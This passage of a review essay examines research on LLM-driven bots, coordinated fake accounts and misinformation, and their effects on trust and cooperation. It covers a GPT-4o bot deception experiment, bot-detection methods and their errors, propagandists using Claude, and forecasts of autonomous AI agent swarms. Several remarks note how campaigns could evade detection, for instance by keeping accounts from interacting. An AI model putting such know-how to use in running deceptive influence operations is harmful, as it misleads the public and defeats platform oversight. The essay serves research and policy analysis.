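Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, recruited 176 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read roughly a dozen political stories drawn from 17 true and 13 false ones, judged whether each was real, and rated how likely they were to share it from 1 to 7. In a pilot, people had judged most of these stories correctly only 50–70% of the time, which left plenty of room for other people's opinions to influence them.

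Every participant saw three comments that people had written during the pilot. One group saw only these. The second group also saw three new comments from bots run by the language model GPT-4o, and the third also saw three bot replies to the human comments. The bots always called true stories fake and false stories real. Participants thought they were reviewing the news with other Prolific workers.

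The table compares both bot groups with the group that saw only human comments. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores normally vary.

| Outcome | With bot comments | With bot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 0.24 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Telling true stories from false ones | 0.61 lower | 0.73 lower |
| Willingness to share true stories | 0.44 lower | 0.19 lower |
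| Willingness to share false stories | No significant change | No significant change |
| Preference for sharing true stories over false ones | 0.68 lower | 0.52 lower |

The effect in the first row looks small because single yes-or-no judgements vary a lot. If people are right about 60% of the time, a fall of 0.24 standard deviations is roughly 12 percentage points. The second row uses one score per person, which is the share of true stories they called real minus the share of false stories they called real. This result is more reliable because the first row's analysis treated more than 1,900 answers from 176 people as if they were independent.

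The bots made people less willing to share true news, but no more willing to share false news. A bot operator may therefore find it easier to stop a true story from spreading than to get a false one shared. Comments reduced the sharing of true stories significantly more than replies did.

The bots impaired readers' judgement most when a story clashed with the reader's politics. In Lu and colleagues' regression, replies cut the odds of a correct judgement by about 58% for readers whose views were entirely opposed to the story's leaning, but by only about 8% for readers whose views entirely agreed with it. Comments showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

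Lu and colleagues suggest that the bots were telling these readers what they wanted to hear. That explanation makes sense when readers dislike a true story, which the bot calls fake, but not when they dislike a false story, which the bot calls real.

People who did better on a test of analytical thinking judged the news more accurately, but the bots misled them about as much as anyone else.

The experiment had no group that saw three extra misleading comments written by people, so it can't show whether language models persuade better than human trolls, or whether any three wrong opinions would have had the same effect. Bots also wrote half of the comments participants read below each story, which is a very high share.

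### When apparent support changes minds

Lu and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Jonas Colliander in which people who saw critical comments on fake news were less inclined to share it or comment on it positively than people who saw supportive ones. The influence of other users' comments can therefore help or harm, depending on who writes them.

Telling people that a belief is popular may do much less. *Unravelling Misinformation in Politics* (2025), the introduction to a journal's special issue, describes an experiment by Littrell and colleagues in which Americans read that many others in their country believed Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had coordinated with Russia. Reading this had no significant overall effect on participants' own beliefs. Most had probably made up their minds years before, whereas Lu and colleagues picked stories that people found hard to judge. If that explains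 the difference, fake endorsement is most dangerous on new or obscure questions, which often include whether to trust an unfamiliar member of a community.

### Vaccine misinformation and a public good

Vaccination resembles a contribution to a public good when it protects others as well as the person vaccinated. Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, ran a randomised trial in the UK and the US in September 2020, before a COVID-19 vaccine was available. Participants saw either misinformation that had recently circulated online or factual information, and said whether they would accept a vaccine to protect themselves or others.

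Compared with factual information, misinformation lowered firm intent to accept a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in the UK (95% interval 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 in the US (95% interval 4.0 to 8.8). Misinformation that sounded scientific was associated with larger drops in intent.

A six-point drop in the share of people who would "definitely" take a vaccine could matter a great deal near the herd immunity threshold. Loomba and colleagues found that this share was already below the level herd immunity was likely to require, so misinformation would have widened the gap.

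The result doesn't show that people became less willing to help each other. Someone who wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous thinks that contributing by getting vaccinated is riskier, and may refuse even if she cares about her neighbours as much as before. In the terms of the misinformation games described earlier, the false belief changes her payoff table without necessarily changing her concern for others.

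Other experiments found smaller effects or none. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, unvaccinated people saw either false information for or against COVID-19 vaccines, or true and neutral information about the pandemic. Vaccination intentions did not differ between the groups. One false item is a weak treatment, and people who were still unvaccinated may already have decided whether to get vaccinated.

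Contact-tracing apps, which warn people who have been near someone infected, are another public good, since each user helps to protect the others. Greene and Murphy, in *Can fake news really change behaviour?*, showed fabricated stories about COVID-19 to 3,746 people. A story about problems with a forthcoming app reduced willingness to download it by 5%, according to the published version, *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior*. Some of the other intentions they measured didn't change.

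### From what people intend to what they do

In an article for Nieman Lab (2021), Greene and Murphy defended measuring intentions as a first step, arguing that people who don't intend to change their behaviour are unlikely to do so. They also noted that their participants read each story only once, while people may see the same story many times on social media.

But an effect on intentions can overstate the effect on behaviour. *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* summarises work by Sheeran and Webb, who found that intentions and behaviour are strongly correlated but that changing someone's intentions doesn't necessarily change what they do.

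Surveys give a rough idea of the gap between people's intentions to get vaccinated and their behavior. Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk (2022), in *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior*, questioned 918 Polish people in February 2021 and again in August. Many who were undecided or opposed at first later got the vaccine. *Declared Intention to Vaccinate against COVID-19 and Actual Vaccination* reports that 96.5% of those who intended to get vaccinated did so, as did 56% of the undecided and 22% of the unwilling.

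These rates can translate Loomba's 6.2-point fall into vaccinations, if people whom misinformation has put off then behave like others who give the same answer:

| Where misinformation moves people who had intended to vaccinate | Fall in their vaccination rate | Fall across the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| To undecided | 96.5% to 56% | 2.5 points |
| To unwilling | 96.5% to 22% | 4.6 points |

The true figure could be even lower, because someone who changes her mind after reading one post may change it back. The figure also depends on the vaccine. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of vaccination in Hong Kong, cites earlier research on seasonal flu in which only about half of those who intended to get vaccinated did so.

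A few experiments have measured actual behaviour. In *Evaluating real-world effects of one-off fake news exposure*, Greene, Brassil and colleagues (2025) showed a fabricated story about food contamination to participants in a study of 2,397 people. They later invited 143 of them to a laboratory to taste the foods in question. Those who had read the story ate about as much as those who hadn't. A second study, with 417 people, confirmed that the result wasn't specific to that story.

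Their third study is more relevant to cooperation. Among 413 participants, those who saw misinformation casting doubt on climate change were less likely to sign an online petition, but two other behaviours didn't change. Signing a petition contributes to a shared cause but takes very little effort, and the result needs to be replicated because only one of the three outcomes changed.

Published research may exaggerate the effects of misinformation, because journals are less likely to print studies that find no effect. *Unravelling Misinformation in Politics*, whose editors welcomed such studies, reports that a mock news story about voter fraud had no significant effect on readers' beliefs about fraud. *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* (Guess, Lockett and colleagues) also concludes that many claims about the effects of false news may be overstated.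 But most of these experiments test only one or two exposures, so they can't rule out larger effects from a campaign that repeats a claim for months.

### Trust in news, government and other people

False news can lower trust even in people who don't believe it. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) asked 2,735 Americans to judge the accuracy of headlines in two online experiments. Depending on the group, between 17% and 83% of the headlines were false. The more false headlines people saw, the less they trusted the news afterwards.

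Altay and colleagues collected 49,158 ratings, or about 18 per person, so participants saw between three and 15 false headlines. Participants had to read these headlines, whereas people who choose their own sources might avoid most false headlines or blame only the outlets that published them.

Ognyanova and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation in action*, surveyed 3,000 Americans before and after the 2018 midterm elections and asked them to install software that recorded their browsing. Exposure to fake news sites was associated with lower trust in mainstream media, regardless of people's politics. Among moderates and conservatives, it was also associated with higher trust in the government, which Republicans then controlled. Much of the false news these people read leaned right and may have made their own side look better.

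This study was not an experiment, and people who visit such sites could have been losing trust in the media for other reasons. It still shows why it is too simple to say that misinformation erodes trust. A false story can increase trust in one institution while reducing it in another, and a campaign may be designed to do both.

Trust in the news also differs from trust in other people. In an online experiment during the pandemic, participants read about people who had either followed or broken public health rules, and neither kind of story affected how much participants trusted each other. The stories were examples of good and bad conduct, not false news, but the result gives reason to doubt that reading about rule-breakers automatically makes people suspicious of strangers.

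### Warnings that make true news less believable

Efforts to protect people from falsehood can also reduce trust. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) used three survey experiments to test fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, and media coverage of misinformation. All three reduced belief in false claims but also made true claims seem less credible. In *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*, Lubag (2024) describes a similar finding from the journal *Journalism Studies*.

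When most of the news people read is true, a small loss of belief in true stories can outweigh a larger drop in belief in false ones. In a hypothetical example, someone reads 95 true stories and five false ones, and a warning cuts her belief in the false stories from 40% to 20% and in the true ones from 80% to 75%. She now believes one fewer false story but also nearly five fewer true ones. Believing one dangerous false story may matter more than rejecting five unimportant true ones, but evaluating a warning still requires measuring its effect on belief in both.

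Not every experiment finds this side effect. Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found that coverage of misinformation reduced trust in news on social media but increased trust in print news. Most such coverage blames social media, which may explain the difference. Greene and Murphy found that a general warning about misinformation, whether worded positively or negatively, did not change how people responded to the false stories in their study.

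Inoculation, which teaches people to recognise common methods of misleading them, may be safer. *Does protection come at a cost?* (2025) concludes that it is unlikely to have side effects, although it may be less effective than earlier studies suggested. It worked better on headlines that used more of these methods, so it might not help people recognise a plain lie in neutral language.

The harm from extra scepticism depends on how people act on it. A warning that makes readers overestimate the number of liars could do the same harm as the blanket distrust described earlier.

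### The norm against sharing falsehoods

Refusing to share falsehoods can itself be a cooperative norm. Each person may enjoy the attention they get from sharing a sensational story, but everyone is better off if people share only what is true.

Repetition weakens this norm. Effron and Raj (2019), in *Misinformation and Morality*, found that people who had already seen a fake headline thought it less unethical to publish and share than people who hadn't, even when the headline was labeled false and they didn't believe it. People who judged a headline less harshly were also more inclined to express approval of it online. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, ran a somewhat different version of the test and also found that repetition reduced condemnation.

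Coordinated accounts are well suited to exploiting this effect because they repeat the same content. Even if a campaign persuades nobody, it could make sharing its stories seem more acceptable. A fact-check might correct what people believe without restoring their disapproval of sharing the stories.

Loyalty to a group can also compete with the norm against sharing false news. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* reports that people were more willing to share false news when it suited their side, especially on issues they saw as moral ones. In two experiments, the added effect of moral conviction was at least half as large as the average preference for news that suited their side. People were also more willing to share true news that suited their side, so the effect may reflect enthusiasm for the cause more than tolerance of lying. The experiments measured willingness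 to share, and don't show whether people who refused would have lost friends or standing in their group.

On existing platforms, a false post can earn as many likes as a true one, but platforms could give accurate posts more social reward. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* tested simulated platforms with "trust" and "distrust" buttons in six experiments with 951 people. When participants received these reactions from others, they became better at sharing true posts rather than false ones.

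A distrust reaction is a small reputational penalty, similar to the smaller trust payments that players in Makovi's study made to people who refused to help. But bots can also use these reactions, and coordinated accounts could undermine the norm the reactions were meant to support by marking a false story as trusted and an honest critic as distrusted.

Another approach is to make people vouch for what they share. *I Think This News Is Accurate* describes an experiment in which 550 Americans considered whether to share 12 real and 12 fake headlines. One group got a warning that the headline might be fake, and another had to endorse its accuracy. Endorsing accuracy reduced the sharing of fake news and increased the sharing of real news. This may work because people don't want to put their name to something false. If so, it will have little effect on the operator of a fake account, who has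 no reputation to protect, but it could still reduce the number of real people who pass the operator's stories on.

### False information in games played for money

Experiments that show people false news and then have them play a trust game or a public goods game appear to be very rare. The closest ones use slanted reports, forged reputations or false identities. In *Fake News, Information Herds, Cascades and Economic Knowledge*, a laboratory study from the California Institute of Technology, Butkovich, Butkovich and colleagues (2018) tested how fake news disrupts the pooling of information. They measured what the group knew, not whether its members cooperated.

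Innocenti and Rohde (2025), in *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*, ran a public goods game with 4,187 people in Germany. Players were in groups of four and had 10 euros each. Each euro contributed paid every member either 50 cents or 10 cents, so the group got back either 2 euros or 40 cents. Players knew the probability of the high return (25%, 50% or 75%), but not which return applied.

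Some players could also choose one of two slanted sources and see one report from it. The pessimistic source always reported a low return when the return was low, but also did so half the time when the return was high. The optimistic source had the opposite bias. The instructions explained both biases, and players learned exactly how likely a high return was given their report.

| | No reports available | Reports available |
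|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 6.94 euros | 6.13 euros |
| Gave nothing | 6% | 9% |
| Gave all 10 euros | 35% | 29% |

Of the players who chose a report, 65% picked the pessimistic source. Those who got its bad news gave 5.82 euros on average, while those who learned from it that the return was definitely high gave 7.62. Bad news was more common, so contributions fell overall, even in groups where the return was actually high and giving less made everyone poorer.

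Players seem to have reacted to the bad news itself more than to what it implied about the odds. After a pessimistic report, the chance of a high return was 60% for players who had started at 75% and 14% for those who had started at 25%, but the two groups' contributions didn't differ significantly. Starting odds also made no significant difference among players who were never offered a report. Players chose their own source, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. But those with selfish motives were less likely to choose the pessimistic source, so selfishness doesn't easily explain the lower contributions.

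If false claims about a shared project work the same way, telling people that a source is biased may not undo the harm. Innocenti and Rohde didn't test sources that hid their bias or lied outright, which could do more harm.

Forged reputations are closer to what fake accounts offer. In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016) had seven groups of 20 people play a prisoner's dilemma over 30 rounds. Players could drop neighbours and propose ties to new ones. They saw how many times each person had cooperated in the last five rounds, but in four of the groups anyone could pay to inflate their own number. Each extra point of reputation cost 4 points of earnings and lasted one round.

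A defector earned 10 points from each cooperative neighbour. A player who had cooperated in only one of five rounds could pay 8 points to appear to have cooperated in three, and would profit if this kept one cooperative neighbour from leaving.

Forgery made no significant difference to overall cooperation, but it changed who benefited. About 60% of players rarely or never bought reputation. The rest bought it regularly, mostly to look average, and cooperated less. These cheaters earned about as much as players in groups without forgery, while honest players earned less. The total level of cooperation doesn't show the honest players' loss, much as the price of misinformation doesn't show Ana's loss when only she believes in the imaginary fine.

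*The Fragility of Reputation under Manipulated Information* reports the opposite result for the group as a whole. In its version of a network cooperation game, cooperation was high and stable when players could see each other's real behaviour, but most of it disappeared when players could pay to falsify their records. Letting players verify records didn't help, because they seldom checked and often checked the wrong people. Samu and Takács also found no benefit from second opinions on gossip.

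The two experiments' results may differ because cooperation depended on reputation to different degrees. Cooperation in Antonioni's groups fell from about 60% to about 50% even when records were accurate, so there was less cooperation for forgery to destroy. The payoffs also made cooperating less risky, since a player facing a defector earned nothing whether she cooperated or not. Price matters too. Very few players bought reputation in a trial session where each point cost 9 instead of 4. Similarly, deceivers in Kopp's simulation could not persist once the cost of deception was high enough. A platform where fake reviews are cheap and members depend heavily on ratings would probably see something closer to the other experiment's collapse than to Antonioni's result.

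False identities can reduce cooperation too. The economist Nattavudh Powdthavee studied a prisoner's dilemma in which some players could misstate their gender. Those who did so were much more likely to defect, and 64% of the people they played against earned nothing. Players whose partner might have misstated their gender also defected more often than others. This comes closer than the surveys on bots to showing that doubt about a partner's identity reduces cooperation, although the players still knew that their partners were human.

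## What bots and coordinated accounts do on real platforms

Participants in an experiment read whatever the researcher shows them, but a fake account on a real platform has to reach people first. Most studies of platforms measure only this reach, including how much bots and coordinated accounts post, who repeats their posts and whom they contact. One study below also measured attitudes and votes, and another followed the ties between activists, which is the closest any of them comes to measuring cooperation. None of the studies below measured how much users trusted one another.

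### How researchers identify bots

Outside researchers can't see who runs an account, so they infer it from behaviour. Usually they train a classifier, a program that learns from accounts people have already labelled. It scores each account using features such as its age and posting rate, and researchers call every account above a chosen cut-off a bot. Much of this research uses Botometer, the tool whose users Elmas studied, but with different cut-offs. One study below used 0.5 and another 0.65, both lower than the usual 0.8.

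When bots are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag as many people as bots, or more. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 10% of the 900 people. Half of the 180 accounts it flags are human. If only 20 of the 1,000 accounts were bots, the same classifier would flag 18 bots and 98 people.

An error rate of 10% is realistic for some groups. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports that Botometer misclassified 10.5% of NASA-related accounts and 14% of female directors. It attributes part of the problem to the training data, because labelers with a narrow idea of how normal users behave will label unusual people as bots. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) spent three months tracking the Botometer scores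 of 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or people. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts that didn't post in English.

Researchers look for coordination by finding accounts that repeatedly post the same links, hashtags or wording, or that repeatedly post at the same moments. If people posted at random times of day, two who shared the same story would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of doing so within ten seconds of each other, and a pair that did this with story after story would probably have a single operator. But activists react to the same speech within seconds, and two strangers may get the same news alert. Researchers therefore need further evidence to show that accounts with matching posts or timing are fake.

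Platforms hold some of that evidence. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) lists internet addresses, login patterns and device information, which outsiders never see. These can tie a network to a country without revealing who ran it or whether a government ordered it.

Language models have made it harder to identify fake accounts by their writing. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a 2023 summary of research by Yang and Menczer, describes more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts. The accounts promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites, used stolen pictures, and replied to and retweeted each other. The best detectors of AI-written text couldn't tell them from human accounts, but their coordination exposed them. An operator who kept the accounts from interacting would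 presumably have been harder to catch.

Researchers have lost access to much of the data they used. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026) uses an archive of posts that Twitter offered to academics and has since closed. The archive lacked posts that users or Twitter had already deleted, and bots' posts are especially likely to be deleted. Platforms also used to give outsiders data on networks of accounts they had taken down. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of such networks and other influence operations between 2019 and 2024. This outside analysis has largely ended, so the public often has only the platform's own account of what it removed.

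### Early studies of bots on Twitter

The best-known evidence that bots spread falsehoods comes from the 2016 US election. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) collected 389,569 articles from 120 websites that fact-checkers considered unreliable, and 13.6 million tweets that linked to them. They took a random sample of accounts that had shared at least one of these articles. Botometer, a bot-detection tool, classed 6% of these accounts as bots, and that 6% had sent 31% of the tweets.

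The 31% figure is less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. The sample was apparently the 915 accounts whose scores the paper plots. If so, the figure comes from about 55 accounts, and a few extremely active ones could change it a lot.

Bots were most prominent in the first seconds after an article appeared. They tended to mention popular users, perhaps to get these users to pass the link on. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal voting. People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted bots as much as they retweeted other people.

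Shao and colleagues then calculated how much retweeting would disappear if they deleted accounts from the network one at a time. Deleting the most influential accounts, few of which were likely bots, removed the most. Deleting likely bots was the second-best way to reduce the number of unreliable articles in circulation. The calculation assumes that nobody would have found the removed articles another way, so it probably overstates what removing bots would achieve.

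Botometer may also have inflated the role of bots. In the Science Media Center's *Social Bots verbreiten zu viel Desinformation* ("Social bots spread too much disinformation"), a 2018 collection of expert reactions, the computer scientist Christian Grimme pointed out that the tool's scores depend partly on what an account posts. Sharing dubious articles might therefore make a person look like a bot. Shao and colleagues checked for a different bias, whether Botometer simply gave higher scores to more active accounts, and concluded that it didn't.

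A second influential study concerned hostility rather than falsehood. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, followed Twitter around the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017. They classed nearly a third of the users as bots and attributed 23.6% of posts to them. Tsvetkova and colleagues give the full breakdown of who contacted whom through retweets, replies and mentions:

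| Contact | Share of all contacts |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 76% |
| Bot to person | 19% |
| Person to bot | 3% |
| Bot to bot | 2% |

Bots directed nine in ten of their contacts at people, while people directed fewer than one in 25 of theirs at bots. Many users may have received a notification from a bot, but few responded.

The bots concentrated on people who were already popular, more so than in randomised versions of the network. Stella and colleagues call this strategic targeting, but a crude script that retweets whatever is trending might produce a similar pattern.

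It is also doubtful that the bots added much hostility. Within each camp, the bots' retweets and mentions had the same tone as those between people. The researchers read 2,413 tweets and found that bots had mainly promoted news headlines from popular accounts. There was real violence on the day of the referendum, so alarming headlines were to be expected. One striking exception was a set of associations around a Catalan hashtag meaning "they are beasts", which only bots had posted. The study didn't test whether anyone who saw these posts became angrier or less willing to deal with the other side.

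The reported share of bots, about a third, is probably too high as well. On test data, the classifier recognised 99% of bots but also mislabelled 12% of people as bots. If it did equally well on the Catalan accounts, a true share of about a quarter would have produced the reported figure, and more than a quarter of the supposed bots would have been people.

### People who spread more than bots

Other studies from the same period found that bots played a much smaller part. In 2018 Vosoughi and colleagues compared how true and false stories spread on Twitter and found that bots had only a limited role. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that people are ultimately responsible for the spread of false news, because bots link equally to true and false stories while people prefer the false ones.

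Both results can be right. Shao and colleagues note that Vosoughi's team studied only stories that fact-checkers had examined, and didn't count bots that reposted a link after a person had posted it. Bots could help many unreliable articles spread early on without determining which ones people go on to share.

Very few people do much of the sharing of misinformation. Nir Grinberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that 0.1% of the American voters they followed on Twitter shared almost 80% of the links to fake news sources during the 2016 campaign. A 2024 study of a much larger panel also found that a tiny minority did most of the sharing. The heavy sharers in that study seemed to retweet by hand, so removing every bot would leave them in place.

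Bots made up only 2.8% of the accounts that shared links to videos in discussions of fraud in a later US election, according to *Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022). This doesn't contradict Shao's 31%, which is a share of posts, whereas the 2.8% is a share of accounts. Only 0.26% of the accounts carried Twitter's verification badge, so few are likely to have belonged to celebrities or politicians, and most appear to have belonged to ordinary users.

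A study of a national referendum in Chile, *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022), also found few bots using strict criteria, and their posts looked much like everyone else's. But some communities in the network consisted mostly of bots and attracted a lot of attention from outside. According to the paper, its bot count may be too low, since earlier reports had found more.

### Did Russian accounts change minds in 2016?

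Reach matters for elections only if it changes what people think or do. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compares exposure with political attitudes and voting among 1,496 Americans who had let researchers link their survey answers to their Twitter accounts. The survey asked about policies and candidates in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how people had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched for posts from the Russian accounts that Twitter had identified.

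One percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian posts. Strong Republicans could have seen roughly nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Trump. In the last month, respondents' feeds contained an average of four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

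Few people had chosen to follow the Russian accounts. By election day, 75–80% of the exposure came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. They estimated from their model that Trump's vote changed by 0.18 percentage points against him, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 in his favour.

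A result like this is informative only about effects large enough for the study to detect.

| Possible effect of the campaign | Does the study rule it out? |
|---|---|
| A shift in issue positions or perceived polarisation of more than 0.2 standard deviations | Yes for 17 of 18 measures, if exposed and unexposed people were otherwise comparable |
| A gain for Trump of more than about 0.8 points | Yes, on the same condition |
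| A change of vote by a tenth of the most exposed 1% | No, since it would move the total by only 0.1 points |
| Effects on Facebook, or through hacked emails | No |
| Lower trust in elections because people heard about the campaign | No |

The second row is less reassuring than the paper suggests. The paper compares the estimate with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which it calls his closest win, but he won Michigan by only about 0.2 points. So the interval doesn't exclude an effect large enough to matter in a very close state. The best estimate is still slightly in the opposite direction, and most of the exposure was among people who were going to vote for Trump anyway.

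The condition in the first two rows also matters because nobody assigned the Russian posts at random. Eady and colleagues compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones, which removes fixed differences between people. But something else could have moved heavily exposed users in the opposite direction and hidden an effect. They also knew only which posts could have appeared in a feed, not which ones people read.

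The last row is the most relevant to trust. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. The survey didn't test this, but such an effect would resemble the harm from exaggerated beliefs about bots discussed earlier.

### Bots and the ties between activists

Li and colleagues looked for an effect of bots on relationships instead of opinions. They studied the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 and asked whether activist groups with more bots around them at the height of the protests were less closely connected that September.

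The researchers' main measure for individuals is clustering, the share of pairs among a person's contacts who are also in contact with each other. Suppose Ana has four contacts, who form six possible pairs. If three of those pairs retweeted each other in June but only one did in September, her clustering fell from 0.50 to 0.17. The researchers counted only human contacts. They measured Ana's exposure to bots by how many links those contacts had with bots. They left out her own links so that her tendency to connect with bots wouldn't affect the result.

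More exposure in June predicted a larger fall in clustering among 3,291 people. It also predicted a larger fall in the share of possible ties between humans that existed across more than 600 small communities. The losses were concentrated among supporters of the movement.

The study measured retweets between activists, not cooperation itself. Losing these ties could make collective action harder, because a movement needs people who will support each other. But a retweet takes almost no effort, and two activists who stop retweeting each other may still march together.

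The paper says that bots "corrode the relational fabric", but its design can't establish that. A simpler explanation is that some groups were unusually active in June. Their members would have gained extra links both to bots and to each other, and the extra links between people would have faded after the protest. The analysis adjusts for how connected people were in May, but apparently not at the peak. The paper also says that the erosion has little to do with the content of bots' messages, although its models don't include that content.

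Among people who weren't supporters, clustering rose with exposure, which is also hard to reconcile with a general corrosive effect. After correcting for overlaps between people's networks, the model gives a coefficient of 0.125 for this group and −0.065 for supporters, whose clustering fell as exposure rose.

Detection errors could matter even more here than in the Catalan study. Li and colleagues classed an account as a bot only when two methods agreed, yet 55% of the 92,078 accounts at the core of the protest still met that test. By their count, only about 12% of interactions at the peak were between two people, compared with 76% in Catalonia, though the two studies covered different events and used different definitions. If the method mistook very active activists for bots, it removed some of the movement's most connected people from the human network and counted them as part of the threat.

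The same researchers' earlier paper, *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), reports a narrower harm, in which activists' mood worsened but they stayed active. Both results could hold if people kept posting but interacted less with each other.

### Campaigns that use AI

Companies and researchers have documented a number of campaigns that used language models. They have much less evidence that these campaigns persuaded anyone, and earlier campaigns give reason to doubt it. In 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted that year's US midterm elections. According to DiResta, 84% of their 705,864 tweets received no likes. One tweet drew 31,303 engagements, so a campaign can occasionally get a large response even when most of its posts get no likes.

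AI reduces the effort needed to produce propaganda. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used the model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor at the Russian outlet Sputnik who used it to produce articles in bulk. Schroeder and colleagues describe a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility among readers, though it doesn't show how many people read the articles.

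Grimme's *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (November 2026) reported signs of AI-made campaigns around the 2024 US presidential election. The method first estimates whether each message is machine-written. It then looks for clusters of suspect messages by user, time and topic, on the assumption that a group of them is stronger evidence than any single one. The method detected artificial campaigns that the researchers had planted in real data. When they applied it to the election data, they found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

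The researchers knew which messages belonged to the planted campaigns, but they didn't know which election messages were part of a campaign. The botnet Yang and Menczer studied shows that detectors of AI text can fail outside the laboratory. Some of the clusters may be campaigns, but others may come from ordinary users, many of whom polish their posts with a model and react to the same news on the same day. The study covers detection and activity, and doesn't measure how the messages affected readers.

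X's August 2026 announcement shows how a large number can mislead. The company said it had found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar reported in the headline of *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* that the posts had gone to "thousands of followers".

Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, searched stored data for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The Next Web reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gather followers. Many of the posts linked to genuine local news about electricity prices, so the activity was coordinated and deceptive but didn't depend on false stories.

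Linvill's search covered fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, and the other 199,800 remain unexplained. X gave no engagement figures and named no operator. Its owner, Elon Musk, also has companies that depend on data centres, so X has a reason to stress foreign involvement in opposition to them. None of this makes the removal a mistake, because an account with no audience can acquire one later and is easier to remove before real users rely on it.

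Removals continued before the November midterms, when X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). A count of suspensions is some evidence of a platform's enforcement and the size of an operation, but an operator who can replace accounts cheaply may lose thousands without much harm to the campaign. Coordination between companies also matters. DiResta reports that dozens of accounts Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China, were still active on X when Stanford researchers checked.

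### Forecasts of autonomous swarms

People appear to have been in charge of all the campaigns above. In their 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of software agents that have lasting identities, divide up the work and adapt to the response. They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

Campaigns run by AI agents are still a concern because the parts already exist. Small models that run on ordinary computers can write short political posts in the voice of an invented person, and agents can plan and share tasks. Schroeder and colleagues argued in 2025 that such agents could imitate the social life of a community, which older bots that repeated slogans couldn't do. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for these campaigns and ran it with up to 100,000 agents.

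The simulator shows that software can organise a campaign of that size among simulated users. On a real platform, the agents would also have to get past account checks and hold the attention of people who can ignore them, and the campaigns of 2022 and 2026 mostly failed at those steps. Better writing may help agents hold attention, but their coordination can still expose them if they keep supporting each other. In Keijzer and Mäs's model, quiet bots spread a view further than busy ones, which suggests that a less active swarm might do better than the earlier campaigns.

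Schroeder and colleagues expect teams of people and models to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and access while models translate and produce content in volume. This seems the safer prediction, since such teams would extend what operators already do.

Schroeder and colleagues also describe how a campaign could affect people who never see it. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, about 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Journalists, teachers and religious leaders who are online pass on what they read through radio and conversation. Their listeners could not tell that the original accounts were fake, and an online correction might never reach them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that people in countries such as Mali and Ethiopia could then become less willing to follow health guidance or take part in peacebuilding.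 That would be a loss of cooperation, but it is a prediction, and nobody has measured it.

### Helpful bots and hidden accounts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia resembles a public goods game much more closely than political arguments on Twitter do. Volunteers give their time to an encyclopedia that anyone can use, and a few people with hidden motives can waste a lot of that time.

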